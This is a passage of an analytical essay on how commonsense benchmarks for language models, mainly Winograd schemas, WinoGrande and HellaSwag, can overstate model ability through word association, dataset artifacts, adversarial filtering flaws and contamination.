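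The comparison still has weaknesses. Marcus and Davis had selected the prompts because a version of the 2020 model failed on them, which probably lowered the 2020 score more than the 2022 score and so exaggerated the improvement. On the other hand, the 2022 answers were often longer, which gave the model more chances to make mistakes. In one story, a woman who wants a dog meets a friend who has to give hers up because someone called Katie is allergic to it. The newer model had the woman adopt the dog, as hoped, but then added that the dog and Katie became best friends, so Davis and Marcus graded the answer a failure. They also knew which version they were grading, and a stricter or more lenient grader could have changed the totals considerably.

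The rerun also did not isolate the effect of size. Alexander called the newer model bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The extra training could account for some of the improvement.

### Pinker's defence of the examples

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker wrote that he saw the examples as "scientific probing of an empirical hypothesis" rather than as benchmarks. The hypothesis was that human language works the way GPT-3 does. Scientists do not settle such a question with one fixed test, and they devise new probes as they learn more. On this view, critics who find new blunders in each new model are doing normal science, and it is unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

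This is a good defence of writing new problems, but how strong it is depends on the hypothesis being tested. The published failures refute the hypothesis that GPT-3 handles everyday situations as reliably as a sensible adult. Few adults would expect grape juice to kill anyone, so that failure counts against the hypothesis even though Marcus and Davis went looking for it.

Pinker's own hypothesis is harder to test this way. A failure counts against it only if people would not fail similarly under similar conditions, and the 2020 tests had no human comparison. Alexander made a very rough comparison by putting the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a very small sample, but the result makes it harder to infer a missing mechanism from poor answers. Five-year-olds reason less well than adults, and Alexander thought it unlikely that this was because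 they lacked some part of the brain that adults have.

A third hypothesis is that systems like GPT-3 will not acquire common sense however large they become. The errors of a single model are weak evidence on this question. GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and did better, so Alexander asked why anyone should expect the improvement to stop short of human level. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, answered that he had never claimed proof. He took the failures that remained after a very expensive trial of scaling as evidence that researchers should seriously consider alternatives. That is a reasonable argument for funding other research, but it doesn't identify a task that larger models will keep failing.

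Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks on which even a GPT-10 would do poorly without new ideas. Marcus replied that if a bigger GPT-3 with no other changes could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, he would post a video admitting he was wrong. This is a much better test of the third hypothesis than the grape juice example, because Marcus stated it before anyone could check it. Its weakness is that developers rarely make a model bigger without changing anything else.

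Pinker said that even if new models avoided all the old blunders, this would not show that human language works like GPT. Similarly, an aeroplane can match a bird at flying without working like one. As further evidence of a difference, he cited the amount of training text GPT-3 needed, about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become quite good at language in about three years.

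He is right that success would not settle the matter. But if the examples tested the hypothesis and the blunders were evidence against it, their disappearance has to count at least a little in its favour.

### How the predictions turned out

These particular errors disappeared quickly. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, nine that GPT-2 had failed and six that GPT-3 had failed, and it answered every one correctly. The prompts had been online for up to three years, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, along with the right answers that Marcus and Davis had explained in their comments and several correct continuations in Alexander's post. The user also reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. This makes it less likely that memorisation is the whole explanation, but a couple of rewordings is a small test.

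Something similar happened in February 2025, after Marcus reported mistakes by GPT-4o, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, which left several states out of a table of all the US states. Benjamin Todd's post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) reports that o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, made none of these mistakes when given much the same tasks. Critics who want to show a limit of current AI therefore have to test the strongest models available, which by now are far more capable than o1.

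Alexander also won a bet about images, which had better terms than the one he had declined. In June 2022 he and a commenter called Vitor chose five prompts, such as a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms. They also agreed on a pass mark of three, a three-year deadline and a judge. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander admits that he declared victory after three months, when outside evaluators thought only one of the five was right. By June 2025 ChatGPT had produced correct images for all five, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won.

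In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but not the conclusion that AI had mastered combining parts into wholes. Any prompt that has been public for three years may have entered the training data. He found half a dozen new failures in under an hour, including a request for a three-headed bear that produced one with two heads. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. New ones have continued to appear, for text as well as images. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, describes a simple reasoning question that most of the models tried in 2026 still failed.

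Alexander was right about the errors that Marcus and Davis published, and right that they were poor evidence of a permanent limit. Marcus was also right that solving a published prompt does not show that a model has mastered the whole class of problems, and that people would keep finding new failures. These predictions are compatible because a model can get better at nearly everything and still make some mistakes that look absurd to a person.

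The dispute over how to build AI is harder to judge. In 2022 Marcus put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander put it at 60%. Models such as o1 start with a language model and add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Todd considers them still fundamentally language models, but someone who thinks Marcus's claim was only about scale could count the added training in Marcus's favour. Marcus and Alexander had not agreed on a definition of a paradigm shift precise enough to decide this.

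The later successes create a problem for the claim that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words. If GPT-4 learned more than that, then training mainly on text can produce more than word correlations, and the failures of 2020 did not reveal a limit of the approach. If GPT-4 also learned only correlations, then correlations are enough to handle the prompts about the grape juice, the table and the lawyer, and GPT-3's failures on them did not show that it had learned nothing else. To find out whether a model relies on word association, researchers need problems that word association does not help solve.

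## Winograd schemas and the attempt to rule out word association

The best-known attempt to write such problems is the Winograd Schema Challenge. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern object that this test rewards deception and evasive small talk. They wanted questions that native speakers find obvious, that need no expert judge, and that a program can't answer just from statistics about which words occur together.

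### The twin sentence as a built-in control

Winograd schemas, the sentence pairs that WinoGrande imitates, get their name from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains a sentence about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, advocated it. Levesque and colleagues begin with a simpler one:

| Sentence | What "it" refers to |
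|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**. | the trophy |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**. | the suitcase |

A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun closest to the pronoun, will be right about one twin and wrong about the other, so it will average 50% over many schemas. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue found in both sentences. The twin is therefore a control, a changed version of a test that separates the intended explanation of a success from a rival one.

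The changed word can still give the answer away. Levesque and colleagues rejected a schema in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or, in the twin sentence, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a schema in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since racecars are strongly associated with speed, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. The trophy and suitcase schema avoids this problem because both objects can be big or small. They called schemas without such clues "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would not help much, as long as nobody had posted the answers online.

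They hoped that matching human accuracy would justify saying that a machine thinks. In their view, a program can beat guessing only by working out what the sentence describes, for instance that one object doesn't fit inside another because the first is too big or the second too small. People do this by using background knowledge that the sentence leaves out, which is what the three authors informally call thinking. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, also hoped that the challenge would turn researchers away from learning from text collections and back to the basic problems of commonsense reasoning.

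For several years the task looked as hard as expected. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun questions of a related kind (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). In November 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained it further on their own WinoGrande questions. They reported that it scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences, compared with 96.5% for people.

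### Associations the authors had missed

Some of the 273 sentences were not Google-proof. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, had people look for sentences in which word statistics clearly favour one of the nouns, and found 37 (13.5%). In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. A 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 got 91.9% of the 37 right and 65.7% of the others.

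Association clearly helped the model, but 37 sentences are too few to explain its result. Without them, its accuracy falls from 69.2% to 65.7%, and random guessing would very rarely score that high on the remaining 236.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two names or nouns in 131 sentences where the swap left the reasoning intact. In one, Emma keeps the ball although she can see that Janie is open. After the swap, Janie keeps it, so the right answer changes from Emma to Janie. A model that relies on the situation described should change its answer every time. The larger GPT-2 changed its answer for 63% of the sentences, and its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. These figures imply that it got both versions right for only 61 of the 131 sentences (47%).

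A smaller version of GPT-2 shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Under one scoring method it got 54.2% both before and after the swap, as if the names made no difference. But it changed its answer in only 27% of cases, so it usually stuck with the same name wherever that name appeared in the sentence. (Changing the answer is not enough either. A program that always picks the first name would do so every time and still be wrong about half the time.)

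### Scoring the twins as a pair

The usual method scores each sentence separately, so it makes little use of the twins. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave a model a point only if it got both twins right. This lowers the expected score from random guessing from 50% to 25%.

Take three invented programs and 100 pairs, or 200 sentences:

| Program | Sentences right | Pairs right |
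|---|---|---|
| Guesses every sentence | 50% | 25% |
| Understands 40 pairs, guesses the rest | 70% | 55% |
| Understands 40 pairs, picks the same noun for both twins in the rest | 70% | 40% |

The second program gets 80 of the 200 sentences right through understanding and about 60 of the other 120 by luck, for a total of about 140. It guesses both sentences correctly in only about 15 of the remaining 60 pairs. The third program also gets 140 sentences right, but it gets no extra pairs because it ignores the changed word. Scoring by pairs therefore lowers the second program's result from 70% to about 55% and the third's to 40%, which is the share that both programs understand.

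Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa, again after training on WinoGrande, on 136 pairs from the original challenge. It got 89.7% of the sentences right but only 79.4% of the pairs. With 28 wrong sentences and 28 failed pairs, RoBERTa must have made exactly one error in each failed pair, picking the same noun for both twins as the third program did. It still got 108 pairs right, whereas guessing would have produced about 34.

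Some of those successes may depend on artifacts, unintended regularities in a dataset that let a solver find the right answer without the intended reasoning. To look for them, Elazar and colleagues removed so much from the sentences that a person could not answer. One check removed both nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". Choice-only tests, which hide the question and show only the answer options, work on the same principle. Without artifacts, a model should get about 25% of the altered pairs right. RoBERTa got 40% with the nouns removed and 34% with only the pronoun part.

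RoBERTa solved the trophy schema, among others, in both damaged forms, although nothing in "because it is too large" points to a trophy. Elazar and colleagues suspect the model had memorised this famous example. They found it on two websites in a February 2019 web crawl that was reportedly part of RoBERTa's training data.

Elazar and colleagues also tested how much the models had learned before any training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the changed word, so the model had to decide whether "the trophy is too ___" should end in *large* or *small*. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 21% of WinoGrande pairs right, slightly below chance. On the original schemas it got 58%, or 55% without the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as associative. Elazar and colleagues trusted the WinoGrande result more because they had found fewer artifacts there,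 and concluded that all the models performed randomly.

That conclusion seems too strong. On the non-associative schemas, the damaged sentences produced pair scores of 34% and 25%, well below ALBERT's 55%, so the artifacts they detected probably don't explain all of its success. The comparison is rough because the damaged sentences went to a different model. They mention that the WinoGrande scores may also be poor because many of its sentences sound less natural than the originals.

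### WinoGrande and its filter

WinoGrande was meant to fix the original challenge's small size and leftover associations. Good schemas are slow to write because both twins have to sound natural, differ in only a word or two and avoid giving the answer away. Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. Sakaguchi and colleagues instead paid crowdworkers 40 cents a pair and collected about 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one. A question was kept if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and they could not answer it from the words around the pronoun alone. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

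People can't spot every pattern that a model can use, so the next stage was automatic. The program, AFLite, is a form of adversarial filtering, which means building a dataset by keeping the items or distractors that defeat a chosen model. It worked as follows:

1. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those questions.
2. The fine-tuned model converted each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
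3. AFLite trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 embeddings. Each classifier then predicted the answers to the questions outside its own training set.
4. For every question, AFLite calculated the share of these predictions that were right. If 50 classifiers had predicted the answer and 45 were right, the question scored 0.9.
5. It removed the 500 highest-scoring questions, as long as they scored at least 0.75.
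6. It repeated steps 3 to 5 on the remaining questions until it could find fewer than 500 to remove (or fewer than 10,000 questions were left).

This left 12,282 questions. One pair that AFLite removed is about a monkey that loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting or, in the twin, dull. A program can solve both sentences by matching positive words with positive words and negative with negative. The twin does not prevent this, because the changed word is itself the clue. But it is also common sense that animals play with things they find exciting. AFLite removes questions that its simple classifiers can answer easily, and it cannot distinguish a shortcut from everyday knowledge that is easy to learn.

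The filter did make the questions harder. When RoBERTa was given only the words around the blank, it scored 50.0% on the test set, exactly chance. More surprisingly, RoBERTa stayed at chance when it trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but reached 74.7% when it trained on about 10,000 from the full training set, which included those AFLite had rejected. The rejected questions therefore taught the model something that helped with the filtered ones. The scores alone don't show whether it was common sense or an artifact that the filter had missed.

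AFLite also often removed one twin and kept the other, which left the remaining question without its built-in control. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure fits what Elazar and colleagues found in the development set, where only 568 of 1,267 questions had a twin. RoBERTa did better on the questions without twins. It got 78.3% on the whole development set and 71.5% on the questions with twins, which works out at about 84% on the rest.

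In MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, Davis said that many of the example pairs in the WinoGrande paper were "seriously flawed", with confusing grammar and pronouns used in ways that English speakers would not use them. Yejin Choi, who led the project, replied that people who speak English as a second language also make grammatical mistakes and still get their meaning across. She said that if humans can answer 94% of the questions, machines should be able to as well.

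Choi's reply counters the charge that the questions are unanswerable, but it doesn't make them good schemas. Kocijan and colleagues give examples from the filtered set. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is which of the two were square, even though the sentence already includes the answer. In another, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is who had terrible nerves. The workers' check and AFLite should both have caught the association between "anxiety" and "nerves". By 2021 the best system on WinoGrande had reached 91.2%, which Kocijan and colleagues did not think reflected much progress in commonsense reasoning.

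### Paraphrased questions and contamination

A model that relies on the exact wording of a question should do worse when someone rewords it. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting the WinoGrande development (validation) questions so that the blank came last. The question about Robert and Samuel, for example, could become "Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so the one with less time to get ready for school was ___". They used five language models to generate paraphrases, chose the best one for each question, and corrected 433 by hand. They also dropped 82 questions with faults such as bad grammar or an obvious association.

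All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower overall on the paraphrases, whether their original scores were close to chance or near 80%.

Memorisation was an obvious possible explanation for high scores. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can raise a score without improving the ability being tested, because the model may reproduce an answer it has seen. The risk is particularly high for old and famous tests. Gevers and colleagues cite findings that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58% of the original Winograd sentences.

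The usual check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. This misses reworded questions, and only someone with the data can do it. Many developers don't release their training data even when they release the model, as with Llama 2 and Gemma 2, so outsiders have to rely on what the developer reports. OpenAI, for instance, reported that GPT-4's training data contained about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande questions. Test questions can also enter later, when a developer trains a model to follow instructions, so a model may have seen them even if the web text it was trained on contained none.

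Gevers and colleagues therefore added two families of models with public training data, Pythia and the first version of LLaMA. They found none of the WinoGrande questions in Pythia's data and 22 in LLaMA's (1.7%), mostly in academic papers that quoted them as examples. They also paraphrased 100 of the original Winograd sentences, which many models have probably seen, and 100 questions from the WinoGrande test set, whose answers are not public. The figures below are percentages of right answers before and after paraphrasing:

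| Model | WinoGrande validation | WinoGrande test (100) | Original Winograd (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78 → 70 | 79 → 70 | 88 → 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 → 68 | 73 → 64 | 86 → 58 |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77 → 67 | 79 → 69 | 91 → 68 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 → 52 | 61 → 60 | 79 → 49 |

Memorised questions can't explain most of the decline on WinoGrande. Pythia 12B lost 11 points on the validation set, although it hadn't seen any of the questions in that form. LLaMA 1 65B lost 10 points. Even if it had answered all 22 contaminated questions from memory and then failed every paraphrase, that would account for only 1.7 of those points. The models lost more on the original Winograd sentences, 22 to 30 points, as expected if memory had helped, but samples of 100 give only rough estimates.

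Gevers and colleagues take the WinoGrande results as a sign that the benchmark overestimates models' reasoning. But when they paraphrased the questions, they also changed the scoring. For the original questions, they put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities of the words that came after it. Those words are the same for both options, so an option's rarity or length matters little. In the paraphrases nothing comes after the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves, without adjusting for length. A model may then prefer "tables" to "tablecloths" because "tables" is the more common word.

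They think the new scoring is the better measure because it measures the model's choice directly, and they suggest it could explain the decline. If so, the results are weaker evidence about the effect of rewording than they first appear. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original questions in their tests, while Google had reported 83.7% for the same model on WinoGrande. That gap is bigger than any model's loss from paraphrasing on the validation questions, which shows how much the procedure can matter. A fairer comparison would present the answer options for both versions as a lettered list and ask for the letter, so that only the wording differed.

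### What a high score is worth now

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's three original authors, conclude that it met two of its three aims: its questions were easy for people and easy to grade, but they did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They say one mistake was to assume that a machine must solve the problem the way people do. They now doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can be an adequate test. They suggest longer tasks, such as reading a document and giving free-form answers to questions, and accept that these would be harder to grade.

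In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem and learn nothing about understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. Machines did meet the challenge without convincing people that they understood language, but the method was not especially narrow. GPT-3 got 88.3% on the original sentences without any fine-tuning on schemas, though that figure is probably too high because some of the sentences were in its training data. Memorization is unlikely to fully explain the models' success, because in 2019 a group of RoBERTa models got 89% on test questions from previously unreleased schemas. Always giving the more common answer to those questions would have scored about 65%.

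Success on schemas is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can work out what a pronoun refers to in a short passage. How much more it shows depends partly on what counts as word association. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) calls resistance to statistics the "least achievable constraint" on a schema. Levesque and colleagues were thinking of simple counts, such as how often *racecar* appears near *fast*. A language model learns much richer patterns, and one of them could connect "doesn't fit in" and "too big" with the object that is supposed to go inside. The twin sentence can't rule this out, because the pattern depends on the changed word just as human reasoning does.

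Whether such a pattern amounts to knowing about containers depends on how widely the model can use it. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the same facts about size apply to a quart of milk in a bottle, to planning how to load boxes, and to programming a robot to load them. A model that could use the facts in all these tasks would have much of what people mean by knowledge, however it had learned them. Schemas test only one use of these facts. They also cover everyday life unevenly. Only one of the original schemas involves reasoning about what people know about each other's beliefs, and none has a pronoun that refers to something the text never names, like "they" in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home".

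We learn little from a current model's high score on the published sentences, because models from 2019 and 2020 already got about 90% and the sentences have been online for years. New schemas, scored in pairs, would be a better test. Davis wrote another 60 in 2015 and was still withholding them in 2022. If a model got both sentences right in 55 of the 60 pairs, it would be very unlikely to have done so by guessing, favouring the same noun each time or recalling memorised answers.

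## Finding the right answer without reading the question

Most commonsense benchmarks have no twin sentences to cancel out artifacts in the answer options, such as right answers that are regularly longer or more sensible than the wrong ones. A choice-only test, which shows a model the options without the question, can reveal these artifacts, because a model should score no better than chance if there are none. Large models score far above chance on HellaSwag in this test, even though its makers used an elaborate procedure to keep such artifacts out.

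### How distractors give the answer away

People who write many wrong answers tend to leave patterns in them. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) mentions SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the solver decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences. A simple program that used only the words in those sentences got 67% right, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Kavumba and colleagues also found superficial cues in COPA, a benchmark of about 1,000 questions that ask for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

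SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, was an attempt to avoid these patterns by having one program write the distractors and others select them. The selection was an early form of adversarial filtering. AFLite, the filter behind WinoGrande, throws out whole questions, but this one kept every question and changed its distractors:

1. Zellers and colleagues took two consecutive captions from a video and cut the second one after its subject, as in "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The rest of the real caption (she nervously sets her fingers on the keys) was the right ending.
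2. A language model wrote 1,023 other endings for each item, and nine of them became its first distractors.
3. They split the items at random, trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and tested the classifiers on the other 20%.
4. In each tested item, they took two distractors that the classifiers had easily rejected and swapped in endings from the pool that the classifiers rated higher.
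5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with new random splits until the classifiers stopped getting worse. Accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.
6. Crowdworkers compared the real ending with five of the surviving distractors, which removed gibberish and endings that were better than the real one.

The classifiers looked only at style, such as the length of an ending, its word choice and how predictable it was. Zellers and colleagues chose not to filter out events that are unlikely in any situation, like riding a horse using a hose. They also warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

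### Why the distractors went out of date

SWAG remained difficult for only a few months before BERT, the Google model on which RoBERTa is based, scored 86.7% on it, close to the human score of 88%. In the HellaSwag paper, Zellers and colleagues investigated why. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it still got 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it got 60.4%. So in most items BERT could identify the real ending from the words it contained, without the context or word order.

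They then reran the filtering with the largest version of BERT as the classifier. With SWAG's original machine-generated endings, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the pool contained too few endings that it misclassified as real. When OpenAI's first GPT model generated the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Filtering can only select from the endings a model generates, so it can't remove the artifacts left by a weak model.

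HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. For the WikiHow items, Zellers and colleagues settled on two-sentence endings, which were long enough for GPT to make mistakes that people noticed but BERT often missed. Crowdworkers then rated the endings over several rounds, and in each round the researchers kept the three wrong endings with the lowest ratings.

The final distractors are thus endings that people rated as bad and BERT rated as acceptable. A later model that rates text more as people do will detect many of the faults that BERT missed, some of which are visible without the context. In an item about a bearded man who is about to shave, one wrong ending has him eating on a ladder while he talks, and another has a man playing someone else's flute.

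An experiment in the same paper had already shown signs of this problem. Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings with the smaller version of BERT, and the larger version, with about three times as many parameters, scored 63% on the resulting questions. They expected that future models might beat HellaSwag by picking up spurious patterns, and proposed building a new version each time this happened, using the best current models to generate and filter the wrong endings.

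### Scores from the options alone

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a large model's score remains when the question is removed. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and chose the answer option with the highest average log-likelihood, first with the question included and then without it. Gopher's developers had removed from its training data any documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation for its scores.

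| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | With the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25.0% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 22.1 points |
| PIQA | 50.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 13.8 points |
| WinoGrande | 50.0% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3 points |

The most worrying result is on PIQA, where Gopher scored 80.5% but got most of the way to that score without seeing the goal the solutions were meant to achieve. On Social IQA and WinoGrande, it was close to chance without the question, so its scores there, though lower than on PIQA, are better evidence that it used the question. Always choosing the longest answer did about as well as guessing on all four benchmarks, so length alone was not the clue.

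Li and colleagues also tested five smaller models trained on the same text. On HellaSwag, the smallest, with 44 million parameters, scored 25.8% from the options alone. Scores rose with model size, to 29%, 36%, 43%, 50% and, for Gopher, 57%. The adversarial filtering worked against the smallest model but increasingly failed as the models grew. On PIQA, scores with the question rose by 18 points from the smallest model to Gopher, while scores without it rose by 13. Someone who saw only the scores with the question could easily have mistaken the whole improvement for better reasoning about household tasks.

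One recommendation is to measure how much a model's score rises when it sees the question, instead of using the ordinary score. This is an improvement, but the maximum gain differs between benchmarks. On PIQA, Gopher gets 73% right from the answer options alone, so even a perfect score with the question would be a gain of only 27 points.

### What is wrong with HellaSwag's endings

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set for faults. Most evaluators use this set because the answers to the test set are not public. In the 2026 revision, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks*, they repeated the check with Gemini 2.5 Flash and more detailed criteria.

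Gemini found at least one implausible distractor in 85.1% of the items. The instructions defined these as endings that are incoherent or garbled whatever the question. Claude had found nonsensical distractors in almost the same share of items, 84.5%, but judged only 1.5% of the right answers nonsensical. Claude also found grammatical errors in 6.1% of the right answers, while 39.4% of items had at least one ungrammatical distractor. Three distractors have more chances to contain an error than one right answer, but if errors were equally common in both, only about 17% of items would have an ungrammatical distractor. A model could therefore do fairly well by choosing the ending that reads best.

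The 85.1% figure depends heavily on how strict the judge is. Two people checked 100 of the items and agreed only 40% of the time on whether an item had an implausible distractor. The published agreement figures imply that one of them saw such a distractor in about 90% of the items and the other in only about 30%. Still, Gemini's labels reflect something that affects models, since every model scored one or two points higher on the items with this label than on HellaSwag as a whole. Those items make up most of the benchmark, so the implied gap between them and the remaining items is larger, very roughly 7 to 13 points.

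Log-likelihood scoring also makes length a clue, because it tends to favour longer endings even after averaging. In half of the items, the lengths of the options differ by more than 17%. Llama 3.2 1B does better when the right ending is the longest, which suggests that length affects scores, although Li and colleagues showed that a model could not score well on length alone.

### How to read an unchanged answer

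Chizhov and colleagues then gave ten models the endings without the question. (For items based on video captions, they kept the word or two that begins the final sentence, such as "He".) The ten models were the eight small ones and the two with 32 billion parameters from their ordinary HellaSwag tests. They scored the larger two by both methods, which gave twelve sets of results.

On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the question was removed. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text had a similar effect. Without the question, 75% of the items could be solved by at least one of the ten models, 39% by at least seven, and 18% by all ten. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the unchanged answers, because many of them were wrong.

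Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question does not play a decisive role in about 68% of cases, and that HellaSwag therefore can't accurately measure commonsense reasoning. But a model that gives the same answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it is there. A person might read every question carefully and answer them all correctly. If the distractors were so poor that she could also guess 65% of the answers without the questions, at least 65% of her answers would stay the same when the questions were removed.

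It is more informative to take the items that a model gets wrong from the options alone and see how many it gets right once it has the question. The published results allow this calculation, though rounding makes the last column approximate:

| Model and scoring | With the question | Options only | Same answer | Errors the question corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, log-likelihood | 45% | 37% | 71% | 22% |
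| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 32B, log-likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, numbered options | 92% | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 32B, numbered options | 86% | 50% | 50% | 82% |

Pythia and Qwen kept about the same share of their answers when the question was added, but adding it corrected about a fifth of Pythia's errors and, with numbered options, about five sixths of Qwen's. Pythia gave the same wrong answer with and without the question on 39% of the items, which suggests that its bias toward certain endings often outweighed the question. Most of Qwen's unchanged answers were right, so they are weak evidence of whether it used the question.

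The larger models clearly use the question when the options are not enough. But a reader who sees only the ordinary HellaSwag score of 92% still can't tell that a model could score 70% without the question. A model that uses the question to correct its errors may also be relying on word association between the question and the right ending, which a choice-only test can't detect.

The same limit applies to WinoGrande. In the 2026 version, Chizhov and colleagues also removed the questions from PIQA, WinoGrande and Global PIQA, a later benchmark modelled on PIQA that covers many languages. Accuracy fell to chance only on WinoGrande. Gopher's fall from 71.1% to 50.8% shows this more clearly, because Gemma 3 12B was not far above chance on WinoGrande even with the question in place. The two options in WinoGrande are names or things from the same sentence, so neither is likely to look badly written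 or absurd on its own. Paraphrases and damaged schemas can still reveal other weaknesses, as they did for the models Gevers and Elazar tested.

### Whether success without the question is a shortcut

Some clues in the options are matters of common sense. A model that rejects an ending because nobody rides a horse using a hose has used knowledge about horses and hoses, even if it never saw the start of the story. A model also uses everyday knowledge when it recognises a sensible household procedure in PIQA without knowing its purpose. Such success undermines the claim that the benchmark tests reasoning from a situation to its consequences, but it still requires some common sense, unlike noticing that right answers tend to be longer.

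A model might also infer the missing question from the options. Someone who sees four endings that mention ripping off tiles, pulling up roofing, skis and a Rubik's cube could guess that the story is about a man working on a roof. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this explanation and two others. They gave four open models only the options from HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag.

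One test for memorisation kept the question but either printed the right answer beside all four letters or left the options blank. Only a model that had memorised the item could then identify the right letter. The models did hardly better than the baseline, so exact memorisation was not the main explanation.

Next they showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was right. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse than when they saw all the options together, so comparing the options must have helped. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test, Mixtral and Phi-2, did better with one option at a time. One would expect this if many of the distractors have faults that a model can detect without seeing the other options.

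To test whether models could infer the question, Balepur and colleagues asked them to write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy was about the same as with the options alone on ARC and MMLU, and higher for three of the four models on HellaSwag. They also checked some of Llama 2's ARC questions by hand. In 43 cases where it had chosen the right answer and written a question that one of the options could answer, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original. None had identical wording, which makes it less likely that the model was reciting them from memory.

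Reconstructing a question from its answers takes some reasoning, and it probably accounts for part of the success on ARC. Its role on HellaSwag is less clear, because Balepur and colleagues did not check the inferred contexts there by hand, as the multi-sentence passages are hard to interpret. The experiment also shows only that models can infer a question when asked, and they may not do so when choosing an answer. Balepur and colleagues conclude that inference can't fully explain the scores, and that the rest may come from artifacts.

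The results for Gopher and the smaller models in its family help explain why HellaSwag can still give developers a useful signal, as its critics acknowledge. Even the options-only score ranked all six models by size, so it evidently tracks general skill with text. But a score that ranks models correctly without any questions is poor evidence that the highest-ranked model has the most common sense.

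### Repairing the tests

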